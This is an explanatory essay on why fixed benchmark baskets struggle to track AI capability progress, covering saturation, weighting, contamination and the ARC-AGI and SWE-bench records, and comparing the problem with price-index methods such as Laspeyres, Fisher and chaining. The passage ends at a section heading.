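# Whether fixed benchmark baskets can track AI capability progress over time

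## What is a benchmark basket, and why does its content matter?

A benchmark basket is a set of weighted tests whose results an organisation combines into a single measure of an artificial intelligence (AI) model's capabilities. The term comes from price statistics, where a statistical office tracks the cost of a basket of goods from year to year. A fixed basket keeps the same tests and weights throughout the comparison period. Companies use the resulting numbers to choose between models, and researchers use them to track how fast AI improves. Test results also help developers and governments identify models that may need stronger safeguards in areas such as biochemistry and cybersecurity, as *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes.

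The tests in a benchmark basket become too easy for new models within a few years, and often sooner, so the people who maintain an index keep replacing them. An index's score for 2026 may then be based on quite different tests from its score for 2023. Even a basket that never changes can make progress look faster or slower, depending on which tests are in it.

### Models, benchmarks and the frontier

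An AI model is a computer program that gets most of its abilities from training on large amounts of data. The models discussed here are mainly language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, which take in text and produce text. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A machine doing a billion operations a second would need about three billion years to do 10^26.

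A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has 66 tasks that a model must carry out by typing commands into a computer's terminal. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, and the score is the share of the 198 attempts that pass a set of automatic checks (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Most scores run from 0% to 100%, but the usable range can be narrower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that random guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and that mistakes in the benchmark can hold even an excellent model below 100%.

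The frontier is the highest score or capability that any model has reached by a given date. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains, OpenAI's GPT-4 set the frontier in March 2023 and held it for roughly a year. Anthropic's Claude 2 came out in July 2023 with a lower score, so the frontier did not change. Claude 3 Opus raised it at the end of February 2024, scoring about 0.3 points above GPT-4 in Epoch AI's table, which is far less than the uncertainty in either model's score.

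*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest anyone has observed on the test. The paper gives HumanEval, a set of programming exercises from 2021, as an example, and mentions similar near-ceiling scores on ImageNet, an image-recognition dataset from 2009. Five models bunched together at 30% meet only the first condition. Akhtar and colleagues call that stagnation, since a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. Matching human performance does not count as saturation either, because models can still differ from one another above the human level. If the test was valid, saturation means that models have more or less solved the task.

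A test can also be too hard to separate models. Ho and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on it, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable. Their example of a test that is too easy is WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, on which the much later models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right. A benchmark can separate models only while their scores are in its middle range, and Epoch AI observes that models now spend very little time there.

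Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20 out of 100 questions and can solve half of the rest. It scores 60, but would have scored 50 without the memorised answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a survey that found pervasive overlap between training and test data across popular language-model benchmarks. One defence is to keep the questions private, as Artificial Analysis does with the 657 office-automation tasks it runs from AutomationBench. Contamination may grow as a public test ages, in which case part of the rise in scores over time would come from leaked answers.

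### Indices and weights

Each benchmark covers little, so testers combine several into a composite index. A benchmark's weight is its share of the total. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index uses nine benchmarks in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for 25%.

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the figures for one model, Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category. The calculation is

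0.25 × 40.6 + 0.25 × 18.9 + 0.25 × 13.0 + 0.25 × 31.7 = 26.05,

against a published total of 26.0. Someone who cared only about knowledge work and the general category, in equal parts, would compute about 36 from the same results. Someone who cared only about coding and science would compute about 16. The model and its answers are identical in all three cases.

There is no neutral set of weights. Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular professions, and it weights each capability by how often it appears in the field's real tasks (*Capability Indexes Methodology*). Its index for finance and accounting gives 30% to multi-step work with software tools and 25% to business knowledge. A benchmark's weight and its number of questions together determine how much each question matters. In the Intelligence Index, CritPt, a physics benchmark with 40 questions, counts for 10%, and AA-Omniscience,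 a factual-knowledge benchmark with 3,000 questions, counts for 15%, so one physics question carries about fifty times the weight of one factual question.

### Three models and two tests

A hypothetical example shows how a basket's content affects measured progress. Three models, A, B and C, are released at equal intervals, and a tester gives each an easy test and a hard one.

| | Easy test | Hard test | Average |
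|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 2 | 21 |
| Model B | 80 | 10 | 45 |
| Model C | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Gain from A to B | +40 | +8 | +24 |
| Gain from B to C | +10 | +40 | +25 |

Progress slows sharply on the easy test and speeds up sharply on the hard one. The average rises by almost the same amount each time, so a reader who saw only the average would conclude that progress was steady.

The arithmetic is correct in every column, and the example has no contamination or measurement error. The columns differ because their questions are distributed differently across levels of difficulty. A benchmark's questions have a distribution of difficulty, as *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) notes, and scores rise fastest while models are improving through the range of difficulty that contains most of the questions. If each test has 100 questions, model B solves 40 easy questions and 8 hard ones that model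 A could not, or 48 in all. Model C then adds 10 easy questions and 40 hard ones, or 50 in all. If the test's designers had written more questions of medium difficulty and fewer hard ones, the counts would have been different for the same three models.

The steadiness of the average is also an accident of the weights. Let *w* be the weight on the easy test and 1 − *w* the weight on the hard one. Then

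gain from A to B = 40*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 + 32*w*,

gain from B to C = 10*w* + 40(1 − *w*) = 40 − 30*w*.

The two gains are equal when *w* is 32/62, or about 0.52, which happens to be close to the equal weights in the table. With 80% of the weight on the easy test the gains are 33.6 and then 16, so the index slows. With 20% on it they are 14.4 and then 34, so the index accelerates. Any of these verdicts is available to whoever sets the weights. (The units matter as well: the essay *General capability* argues that the same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the vertical axis.)

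The choice of weights affects the measured pace of progress but not the order of these three models. Model C beats model B, and model B beats model A, on both tests and therefore on any weighted average of them.

People sometimes draw conclusions about the pace of progress from tests that leave models little room to improve. In November 2024, The Intrinsic Perspective's *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level* pointed to scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with subjects from mathematics to law, and concluded that no model had made significant progress on it since early 2023. The essay also cited other evidence, including press reports that OpenAI's next model was a smaller step than earlier ones. But the argument from MMLU was weak for the reason illustrated by the easy column in the table. Leading models already answered most of the questions correctly, so their scores could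 only have risen slightly, whether or not progress had slowed.

### Ranking, measuring change and forecasting

People want an index for at least three purposes: to rank the models available today, to measure change over time, and to forecast. A basket can work well for one of these purposes and badly for another.

A basket for ranking current models needs tests on which they get different scores. It doesn't matter whether a model from 2019 could have answered any of the questions. Saturated tests only shrink the differences between models. If nine of ten equally weighted tests are saturated, a 20-point lead on the tenth becomes a 2-point lead in the index. It is therefore sensible to drop old tests and add hard ones as often as necessary. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a minor revision in August, it said it updates the index regularly to keep it as useful as possible for developers.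 It applied the revision to all the results on its site. Such a change doesn't hurt a developer choosing between models, as long as every model on the list has a score under the same version.

Measuring change over time requires nearly the opposite. Old and new models need scores on the same tests, or at least on tests linked by a chain of other models, and the tests have to cover the whole range of ability in between, which is now very wide. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* says that it would make little sense to run GPT-2 and GPT-3 on most modern benchmarks, and that models had largely saturated the earlier benchmarks by around GPT-4. So a tester who discards easy tests to separate current models more clearly also discards the only tests on which older models scored much above zero. Epoch AI built its index to follow trends over longer spans and perhaps detect changes in pace.

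Safety policy may come to depend on such measurements. Several AI companies have committed to extra precautions if a model greatly speeds up AI progress, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes that the common criterion be a model that makes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. The paper proposes fitting a trend line to each company's scores on Epoch AI's index, then comparing the company's newest frontier model with the one before it. Suppose one company had released models A, B and C six months apart, and take the gain from A to B as the trend. On the hard test, progress from B to C is exactly five times faster than the trend, so the company has crossed the threshold. On the easy test, progress has slowed to a quarter of its earlier pace, and on the average it has hardly changed.

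Forecasting needs a record of past change and a scale with room for future models. The average in the table rises by about 25 points with each model, so extending the trend gives model D a score of 95 and model E a score of 120, on a scale that stops at 100. That limit forces the trend to flatten by model E, however fast AI improves. Epoch AI explains that its index has no maximum. This removes the obstacle, but the index still needs tests that the strongest models can fail. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that nobody can forecast benchmark scores for the AI of 2035 because nobody has yet written benchmarks hard enough to challenge it.

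A forecast also depends on whether the basket covers the ability being forecast. Second Thoughts notes that someone with speech-recognition scores from 2013 might have made a fair guess at speech recognition in 2015, but could not have anticipated the rise in reading comprehension after 2016. By 2018, language models had passed human scores on a reading-comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. A basket of reading tests could have ranked those models well and still been a poor guide to when people would use them.

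### Four kinds of reference set

A basket of tests is one of four kinds of reference set in use. It measures a model by its score on a set of tasks, as in the indices of Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI. The second kind uses human time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The third kind is a fixed text that the model's developer kept out of the training data, and the measure is the model's average error in predicting each next token (a word or part of a word). The fourth is a compute standard, for which researchers hold a level of performance constant and track how much training compute is needed to reach it as methods improve.

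Each of these still requires choosing content. For example, OpenAI reports prediction error on its own internal codebase, but concedes that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data.

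## How long does a fixed basket stay informative?

Epoch AI estimates that leading models typically outgrow a benchmark within one to three years. Ho and colleagues note that it sometimes takes only months. A fixed basket can therefore track the frontier for only a limited time. Its designer can extend that time by including tests that are far too hard for models at the start, but these tests add almost nothing to the measurement until models begin to pass some of their tasks.

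### Floors and ceilings

Two mathematics tests in Epoch AI's data show how a benchmark can be too easy or too hard to be informative. GSM8K consists of school word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME imitates a contest for strong American high-school students. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on the mock AIME. No model in the data from before July 2024 scored above 7% on the mock AIME. OpenAI's o1-mini then scored 47% in September 2024, followed by o1 with 73% in December 2024, o3 with 84% in April 2025, and GPT-5 with 91% in August 2025.

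An equally weighted basket of these two tests could have risen by at most seven points between March 2023 and June 2024, with four from the room left on GSM8K and three from the mock AIME. It would then have risen sharply. Some of that jump was real, since the o1 models were OpenAI's first to reason at length before answering. But much of the earlier flatness came from the basket having too few questions of medium difficulty.

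A little algebra shows how fast the information disappears. Suppose, as Ho and colleagues do, that a model's score *s* follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as its capability grows. A small gain in capability then raises the score by an amount proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.25 at a score of 50%, 0.0475 at 95% and 0.0099 at 99%. Random error shrinks near the ends too, but more slowly: with *n* questions it is about √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). Dividing the gain by the error leaves a quantity proportional to

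√(*n* × *s*(1 − *s*)).

To detect the same small gain in a model's log-odds of answering correctly, with the same reliability, a tester needs about five times as many questions when the model scores 95% as when it scores 50%, and about 25 times as many when it scores 99%. The same multiples apply at 5% and 1%.

Many tests have less room than this. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, guessing earns 25%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the practical maximum at about 93%, because roughly 6.5% of the questions contain errors. That leaves about 68 points between guessing and the maximum. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, covering 28% of that range, and by 2023 GPT-4 had covered 90% of it with a score of 86.4%.

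### Measured lifetimes

In the largest systematic count, Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text-based benchmarks at a single point in time. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the estimated random error in that gap. Their saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is this ratio, so it is close to 1 when the gap is much smaller than the error. Twenty-nine of the 60 scored at least 0.7, the level they call high saturation. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant.

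These figures are hard to reconcile with a life of one to three years. If every benchmark saturated that fast, nearly all the five-year-old ones would be saturated by now. Selection probably explains part of the difference. Akhtar and colleagues chose benchmarks that developers still used and that had reasonably current leaderboards, so a test that stopped separating models years ago was less likely to be included.

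The count of 29 also depends on the index's use of the square root of the number of questions, which is meant to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. A hypothetical test with 400 questions, on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%, has an index of 0.86, which counts as high saturation. With the actual number of questions, the index would be 0.05, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues used the actual number across their sample, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories, but their order barely changed, so the ordering is more trustworthy than the count.

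In the same study, larger tests were less saturated, but the formula for the saturation index includes test size, which accounts for part of that relationship. Keeping the questions private made no detectable difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age.

It is hard to predict how long a benchmark will stay informative while models still score near the bottom of its range. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks, including FrontierMath Tier 4, were well beyond the best models. They warned that they had probably overestimated the difficulty, because few models had yet scored well on the newest tests. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* from ASCII.jp.

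### The ARC-AGI record

Akhtar and colleagues cited ARC-AGI as an expert-made benchmark that had resisted saturation. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests, now in its third version, that the nonprofit ARC Prize designs to be easy for people and hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each task in the second version was solved by at least two members of the public with no special training.

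The ARC-AGI-2 benchmark gave useful readings for about a year. Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025. By December, the highest score ARC Prize had verified for a commercial model was 37.6%, from Claude Opus 4.5. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 89.2% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November.

The third version of ARC-AGI puts models in small, game-like environments without instructions, where they have to work out the rules and the goal. It stayed informative for about six months. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that frontier models scored under 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in early July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% two weeks later, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September.

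Four models from ARC Prize's list show how differently the three versions separate the same models:

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open (October) | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tie on the first version but differ by about two points on the second and 70 points on the third. Muse Spark Open and Inkling 2 Small differ by 24 points on the second version but only about two on the third, where both score near the bottom of the scale. On the first version, ten entries in the full list score exactly 98.5%.

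Even the near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on the software through which the model plays. ARC Prize's standard setup is the same for every developer, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. An adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model's best score was 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. When ARC Prize varied how much reasoning the model did, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup but only from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted one. The tasks were therefore still informative on the standard setup, even though the model had saturated them on the adapted one.

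Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a common objection among researchers, that rival developers cannot use OpenAI's adapted setup. ARC Prize regards the standard and adapted setups as answers to different questions and now reports both. The choice of setup can change the ranking. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's standard score for GPT-6.2 Astra as 70.3%, and elsewhere he gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2, which puts Fable 5.2 ahead on the standard setup. In ARC Prize's list, which has one figure per entry, GPT-6.2 leads by 100% to 97.72%.

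### Failing before the ceiling

SWE-bench Verified stopped being informative while models still seemed to have about a fifth of its tasks left to solve. Its 500 tasks come from real problem reports for 12 open-source Python projects. A model changes the project's code, and hidden automatic tests check the result. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each candidate task, and its scores became a standard part of new model announcements. But the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, and OpenAI investigated why.

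OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Often the tests rejected correct solutions. The tests for one task required a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description didn't mention. Tests for other tasks checked for features that the model hadn't been asked to write.

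About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the leading models had almost reached that score. The audit also suggests a higher error rate than the 5–10% that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimated earlier.

Models did pass some of these tasks, apparently because they had seen the material in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a detail that the tests required but the task description left out. That detail came from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorised material. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. This shows that the models had been exposed to the material, but not how much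 the exposure raised their scores. In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro.

The replacement didn't stay informative for long either. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. A separate audit in the online post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. If OpenAI's estimate is right, only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix can pass.

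Changes in the testing software can make older and newer scores incomparable even when the tasks stay the same. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its setup for SWE-bench Verified, including the tools and token limits it gave the models, and scores rose significantly. Epoch AI re-ran key models, and its default graph now leaves out results from the old setup.

### Levels and rankings

Rebuilding an old test from scratch is a direct way to find out whether gains on it were real. Benjamin Recht and colleagues did this for the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, which they attributed to slightly harder images rather than years of tuning against the old ones. The models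 stayed in nearly the same order, so the old scores were still a good guide to which models were better, even though they overstated accuracy on new images. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one.

Contamination can distort rankings as well as levels. Suppose two language models can solve 50% and 55% of a test's questions without memorisation. If both have memorised 20% of the test, they score 60% and 64%. Both scores are too high and the gap is slightly too small, but the order is right. If the weaker model has memorised 20% and the stronger one only 5%, they score 60% and about 57%, so the order reverses. If newer models have generally memorised more than older ones, the measured trend is too steep even when every ranking is correct.

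### Room at the top depends on the scoring rule

A test that looks saturated under one scoring rule can still separate models under another. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants and ran the models on them repeatedly. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When credit required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, which widened the spread from two points to about twelve.

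Simple probability explains much of the effect. If a model answers correctly with probability *p* each time, and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right with probability *p*⁴. Models with 97% and 98% accuracy would get all four right 88.5% and 92.2% of the time, so the gap between them grows from one percentage point to nearly four. Real errors are not independent, since a model that misreads a picture once will often misread it again, so the actual figures will differ.

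The low consistency scores partly reflect how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. At least one of five models had to fail each original question at least once in four tries, which removed any question that all five answered correctly every time. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail on elementary questions in general. They do show that whether models reach a test's ceiling depends on the scoring rule as well as the questions. A stricter rule could keep an old basket informative for longer, but extending the series backwards would require repeated runs of the old models.

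### What a fixed test still measures well

Within its working range, a fixed test gives an exact comparison on the tasks it contains, provided the setup and scoring stay the same. In Epoch AI's data, the three Llama 2 models that Meta released in July 2023 scored 17%, 34% and 70% on GSM8K, in order of size. The largest solved about four times as many problems as the smallest, a comparison that doesn't require estimating the relative difficulty of two tests. This does not mean the largest model is four times as capable, because the ratio would differ on an easier or harder set of problems.

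A saturated test can also reveal a loss of capability. If a new model scored 60% on GSM8K, where GPT-4 scored 92% in 2023, its developer would know something had gone wrong.

Old tests also remain useful for measuring weaker models. In October 2026, long after the leading models had tied on ARC-AGI-1, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 22.7% on it and 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2. For models at that level, ARC-AGI-1 is still the most informative of the three ARC-AGI versions.

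## How does economics compare periods when the basket changes?

Statistical offices dealt with ageing baskets long before AI researchers did. Households change what they buy, old products disappear and new ones arrive, but governments still want to know how much prices have risen over ten or twenty years. Economists have worked out which errors come from changing the basket, which come from keeping it fixed, and how much a better formula can reduce them.

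### Old weights, new weights and averages

A price index compares the cost of buying the same things in two periods. In 1823 Joseph Lowe proposed that the government draw up a representative list of goods and track its cost, as Diewert and Shimizu (2025) recount in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*. Lowe also suggested updating the list every five years. Later economists wanted a more exact rule for choosing the quantities, and there were two obvious candidates. The Laspeyres index uses the quantities that people bought in the earlier period, and the Paasche index uses those from the later period. Write *p*₀ and *q*₀ for the price and quantity of each good in the earlier period, *p*₁ and *q*₁ for those in the later one, and Σ for a sum over all goods. Then

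Laspeyres = Σ*p*₁*q*₀ / Σ*p*₀*q*₀,

Paasche = Σ*p*₁*q*₁ / Σ*p*₀*q*₁.

Suppose that coffee and tea each cost $1 a packet, and households buy 10 packets of each. Coffee then falls to $0.50, and households buy 30 packets of coffee and 5 of tea. The two indices are

Laspeyres = (0.5 × 10 + 1 × 10) / (1 × 10 + 1 × 10) = 15/20 = 0.75,

Paasche = (0.5 × 30 + 1 × 5) / (1 × 30 + 1 × 5) = 20/35 ≈ 0.57.

Prices fell by 25% with the old weights and by 43% with the new ones. Both baskets are real, and neither has a better claim to be the right one. Irving Fisher therefore recommended the geometric mean of the two:

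Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche) = √(0.75 × 0.571) ≈ 0.655.

The Törnqvist index takes an average at an earlier stage. It weights the logarithm of each good's price ratio by the average of the good's spending shares, *s*₀ and *s*₁, in the two periods:

ln(Törnqvist) = Σ ½(*s*₀ + *s*₁) ln(*p*₁/*p*₀).

Coffee's share of spending rises from 50% to 75%, for an average of 62.5%, and tea's price does not change. The index is therefore 0.5 to the power 0.625, or about 0.648, close to the Fisher value.

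In 1976 the economist Erwin Diewert gave a theoretical reason for preferring the Fisher and Törnqvist formulas. If households always reach their standard of living at the lowest possible cost, the true change in the cost of living is the ratio of that lowest cost at the new prices to the lowest cost at the old ones. Nobody can observe this ratio, because it depends on the households' preferences. But for certain kinds of preferences, a formula that uses only observed prices and quantities equals it exactly. The Laspeyres index is exact for households that buy goods in fixed proportions whatever the prices, a very restrictive assumption. The Fisher and Törnqvist indices are each exact for a flexible family of preferences, meaning one that can match the level, slopes and curvature of any smooth preferences at a given point. Diewert called an index with this property superlative, a word he took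 from Fisher.

The argument depends on strong assumptions, including that all households share the same preferences and face the same prices. Diewert and Shimizu acknowledge that many price statisticians reject it for that reason. The tests described below support the Fisher index independently of this argument.

### Substitution bias

In the example, the old basket costs $15 at the new prices. A household with $15 could buy that basket and be as well off as before, or perhaps do better by swapping some tea for coffee. The cost of maintaining the old standard of living has therefore fallen by at least 25%, and probably by more. The Laspeyres index doesn't include the additional fall because it is calculated as if nobody responded to the change in prices. Economists call this error substitution bias.

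In 1996 the Boskin Commission, a group of economists reporting to the US Senate Finance Committee, estimated the bias in the US consumer price index. *“Chain drift” in the Chained Consumer Price Index* (Cage, Williams and Church, 2021) reports that the commission attributed 0.15 percentage points a year to substitution between categories, such as from steak to chicken, and 0.25 to substitution within a category, such as from whole to low-fat milk. Together these would make an index about 8% too high after 20 years. The commission estimated the total bias at about 1.1 points a year, with more than half coming from new products and improvements in quality.

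### New and disappearing goods

All four formulas need a price for each good in both periods, so they cannot handle a good that was on sale in only one of them. A matched-model index, which follows only products sold in both periods, simply leaves such goods out. (Hedonic indices instead use regression to hold measured quality constant.)

John Hicks suggested in 1940 that a price index could treat a new good as if it had already been on sale at its reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy it. If a new kind of coffee sells for $1 and its reservation price in the previous period was $1.30, the index includes a 23% fall in its price, just as it would for an existing good.

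Reservation prices are difficult to use because they have to be estimated from a model of preferences, and the estimates depend largely on which model is chosen. Diewert and Shimizu describe estimates from Japanese data on rice sales. Under one model, the reservation prices of missing products were on average 25% higher than the predicted prices of products on sale, and under another they were 32% higher. A third model, very common in economic research, makes every reservation price infinite.

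Robert Feenstra showed in 1994 that this third model can still give a finite value for new products. It describes households' willingness to switch between any two products with a single number, the elasticity of substitution *σ*, which has to be greater than 1. Let *λ*₀ and *λ*₁ be the shares of spending in each period that go to products available in both. Then

full index = index for the shared products × (*λ*₁/*λ*₀)^(1/(*σ* − 1)).

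If nothing disappears and new products take 20% of spending, then *λ*₀ = 1 and *λ*₁ = 0.8. A high *σ* means the new products are close substitutes for the old ones, so they add little.

The economists got two very different values of *σ* from the rice data, depending on whether they estimated the households' satisfaction from what they bought or the cost of reaching a given level of satisfaction. In theory, both describe the same preferences. The cost version gave 5.04, which would make the new products in this example worth a 5.4% fall in prices, while the satisfaction version gave 23.09, which would make them worth a fall of only 1.0%. The satisfaction version fitted the data much better, and Diewert and Shimizu found the same pattern for cereal, spaghetti and cheese. They conclude that published estimates of the gains from new products are probably too high. In *On the Theory and Practice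 of Proper Indexes*, Diewert (2026) judges that existing index theory has not dealt adequately with the rapid arrival and disappearance of products.

### Splicing and chaining

Statistical offices can avoid estimating reservation prices by changing the basket at a date when they can price both the old version and the new one. Suppose an index stands at 120 in January, and the new basket costs $80 in January and $84 in June. The spliced index for June is

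120 × 84/80 = 126.

The old basket determines the change up to January, and the new basket determines it afterwards. The splice requires only one month in which both baskets have prices.

A chained index makes such a splice every period. Write *P*(0→1) for the index that compares period 1 with period 0. The chained comparison of period *t* with period 0 is

*P*(0→1) × *P*(1→2) × … × *P*(*t*−1→*t*).

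The case for chaining is strongest when products come and go quickly. Diewert (2021) reports in *Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem* that 2 or 3% of price quotes disappear each month in many economies. At that rate, between 22% and 31% of the original products would be gone after a year. A comparison with last month can therefore use nearly all the products on sale, but one with a month five years ago might use very few. Chaining also brings the Laspeyres and Paasche indices closer together, provided prices and quantities follow smooth trends. For these reasons, an international manual for price statisticians recommended monthly chaining in 2004, using the Fisher, Törnqvist or a similar formula.

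### Chain drift

That advice can fail badly when prices go down and up again. Return to the coffee sale, and suppose that in the third period coffee goes back to $1 and households go back to buying 10 packets of each. The first link of the chained Laspeyres index is 0.75, as before. The second link uses the quantities from the sale:

(1 × 30 + 1 × 5) / (0.5 × 30 + 1 × 5) = 35/20 = 1.75.

The chained index is 0.75 × 1.75 ≈ 1.31, which means 31% inflation, even though every price and quantity is back where it started. After ten such sales, the index would be about 15. A direct Laspeyres comparison of the first and third periods gives exactly 1.

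The error arises because the index weights coffee at 10 packets when its price falls and at 30 packets when its price rises. The chained Paasche index has the opposite error and ends at 0.76. The two errors cancel in the chained Fisher index, which returns to 1.

Even the Fisher index drifts if quantities take longer than prices to recover. Suppose that after the sale households still have coffee in the cupboard, so they buy only 2 packets in the third period, along with 10 of tea, and return to 10 of each in the fourth. The chained Fisher index is then 0.905 in the third period and stays there in the fourth, because prices don't change between the two. Diewert and Shimizu give a similar example, based on a Dutch detergent whose sales rose about a thousandfold when its price halved. In their example, the chained Fisher index ends 2% too low and the chained Laspeyres index ends 87% too high.

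Drift can also come from the type of average. Cage and colleagues cite an example with two goods whose prices alternate between $1 and $2. When one price doubles, the other halves, and the simple average of the two ratios is (2 + ½)/2 = 1.25. An index that chained these averages would show 25% inflation every period, even though both prices return to their starting levels every second period.

In official statistics the problem can be much smaller. Cage and colleagues estimated that drift in a version of the US consumer price index chained monthly with the Törnqvist formula added 0.11% to measured price change between December 1999 and December 2017. A Laspeyres index chained monthly drifted substantially over the same period. Each component of a national index averages many products, so it moves fairly smoothly, unlike the price of an individual product. *Multilateral Methods, Substitution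 Bias, and Chain Drift* (2020) reports significant drift even in indices that match the assumed preferences exactly, and attributes it to how prices change over a product's life, particularly in clearance sales at the end.

### Why no formula passes every test

Economists also judge index formulas by whether they behave sensibly in simple cases. Three tests matter most here:

- **Identity.** If every price is the same in both periods, the index equals 1, whatever the quantities.
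- **Time reversal.** The index from period 0 to period 1, multiplied by the index from 1 back to 0, equals 1.
- **Circularity.** The index from 0 to 1, multiplied by the index from 1 to 2, equals the direct index from 0 to 2.

| Formula | Identity | Time reversal | Circularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | yes | no | no |
| Paasche | yes | no | no |
| Fisher | yes | yes | no |
| Törnqvist | yes | yes | no |
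| Lowe (one basket for all periods) | yes | yes | yes |

In the coffee sale, the Laspeyres index fails time reversal because it gives 0.75 going forwards and 1.75 coming back. Diewert and Shimizu list 21 tests, not including circularity, and report that the Fisher index is the only formula comparing two periods that passes all of them.

A short proof shows why changing weights cause the trouble. Take any index that passes the circularity test, and measure every period against one fixed reference period. Call the result *g*(*p*, *q*), since it may depend on a period's prices and quantities. Circularity then requires

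*P*(1→2) = *g*(*p*₂, *q*₂) / *g*(*p*₁, *q*₁).

If prices are the same in periods 1 and 2 but quantities differ, the identity test requires the ratio *g*(*p*, *q*₂)/*g*(*p*, *q*₁) to be 1. This holds for any quantities, so *g* does not depend on them. An index that passes both tests therefore cannot adjust its weights to what people are buying. Lowe's index passes because its basket never changes, and an unweighted geometric mean of price ratios passes because it does not use quantities.

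Fisher knew of this conflict and chose to give up circularity. He argued that comparing 1913 with 1914 requires different weights from comparing 1913 with 1915, so he saw no reason to expect the comparisons to multiply together perfectly.

### Comparing all periods at once

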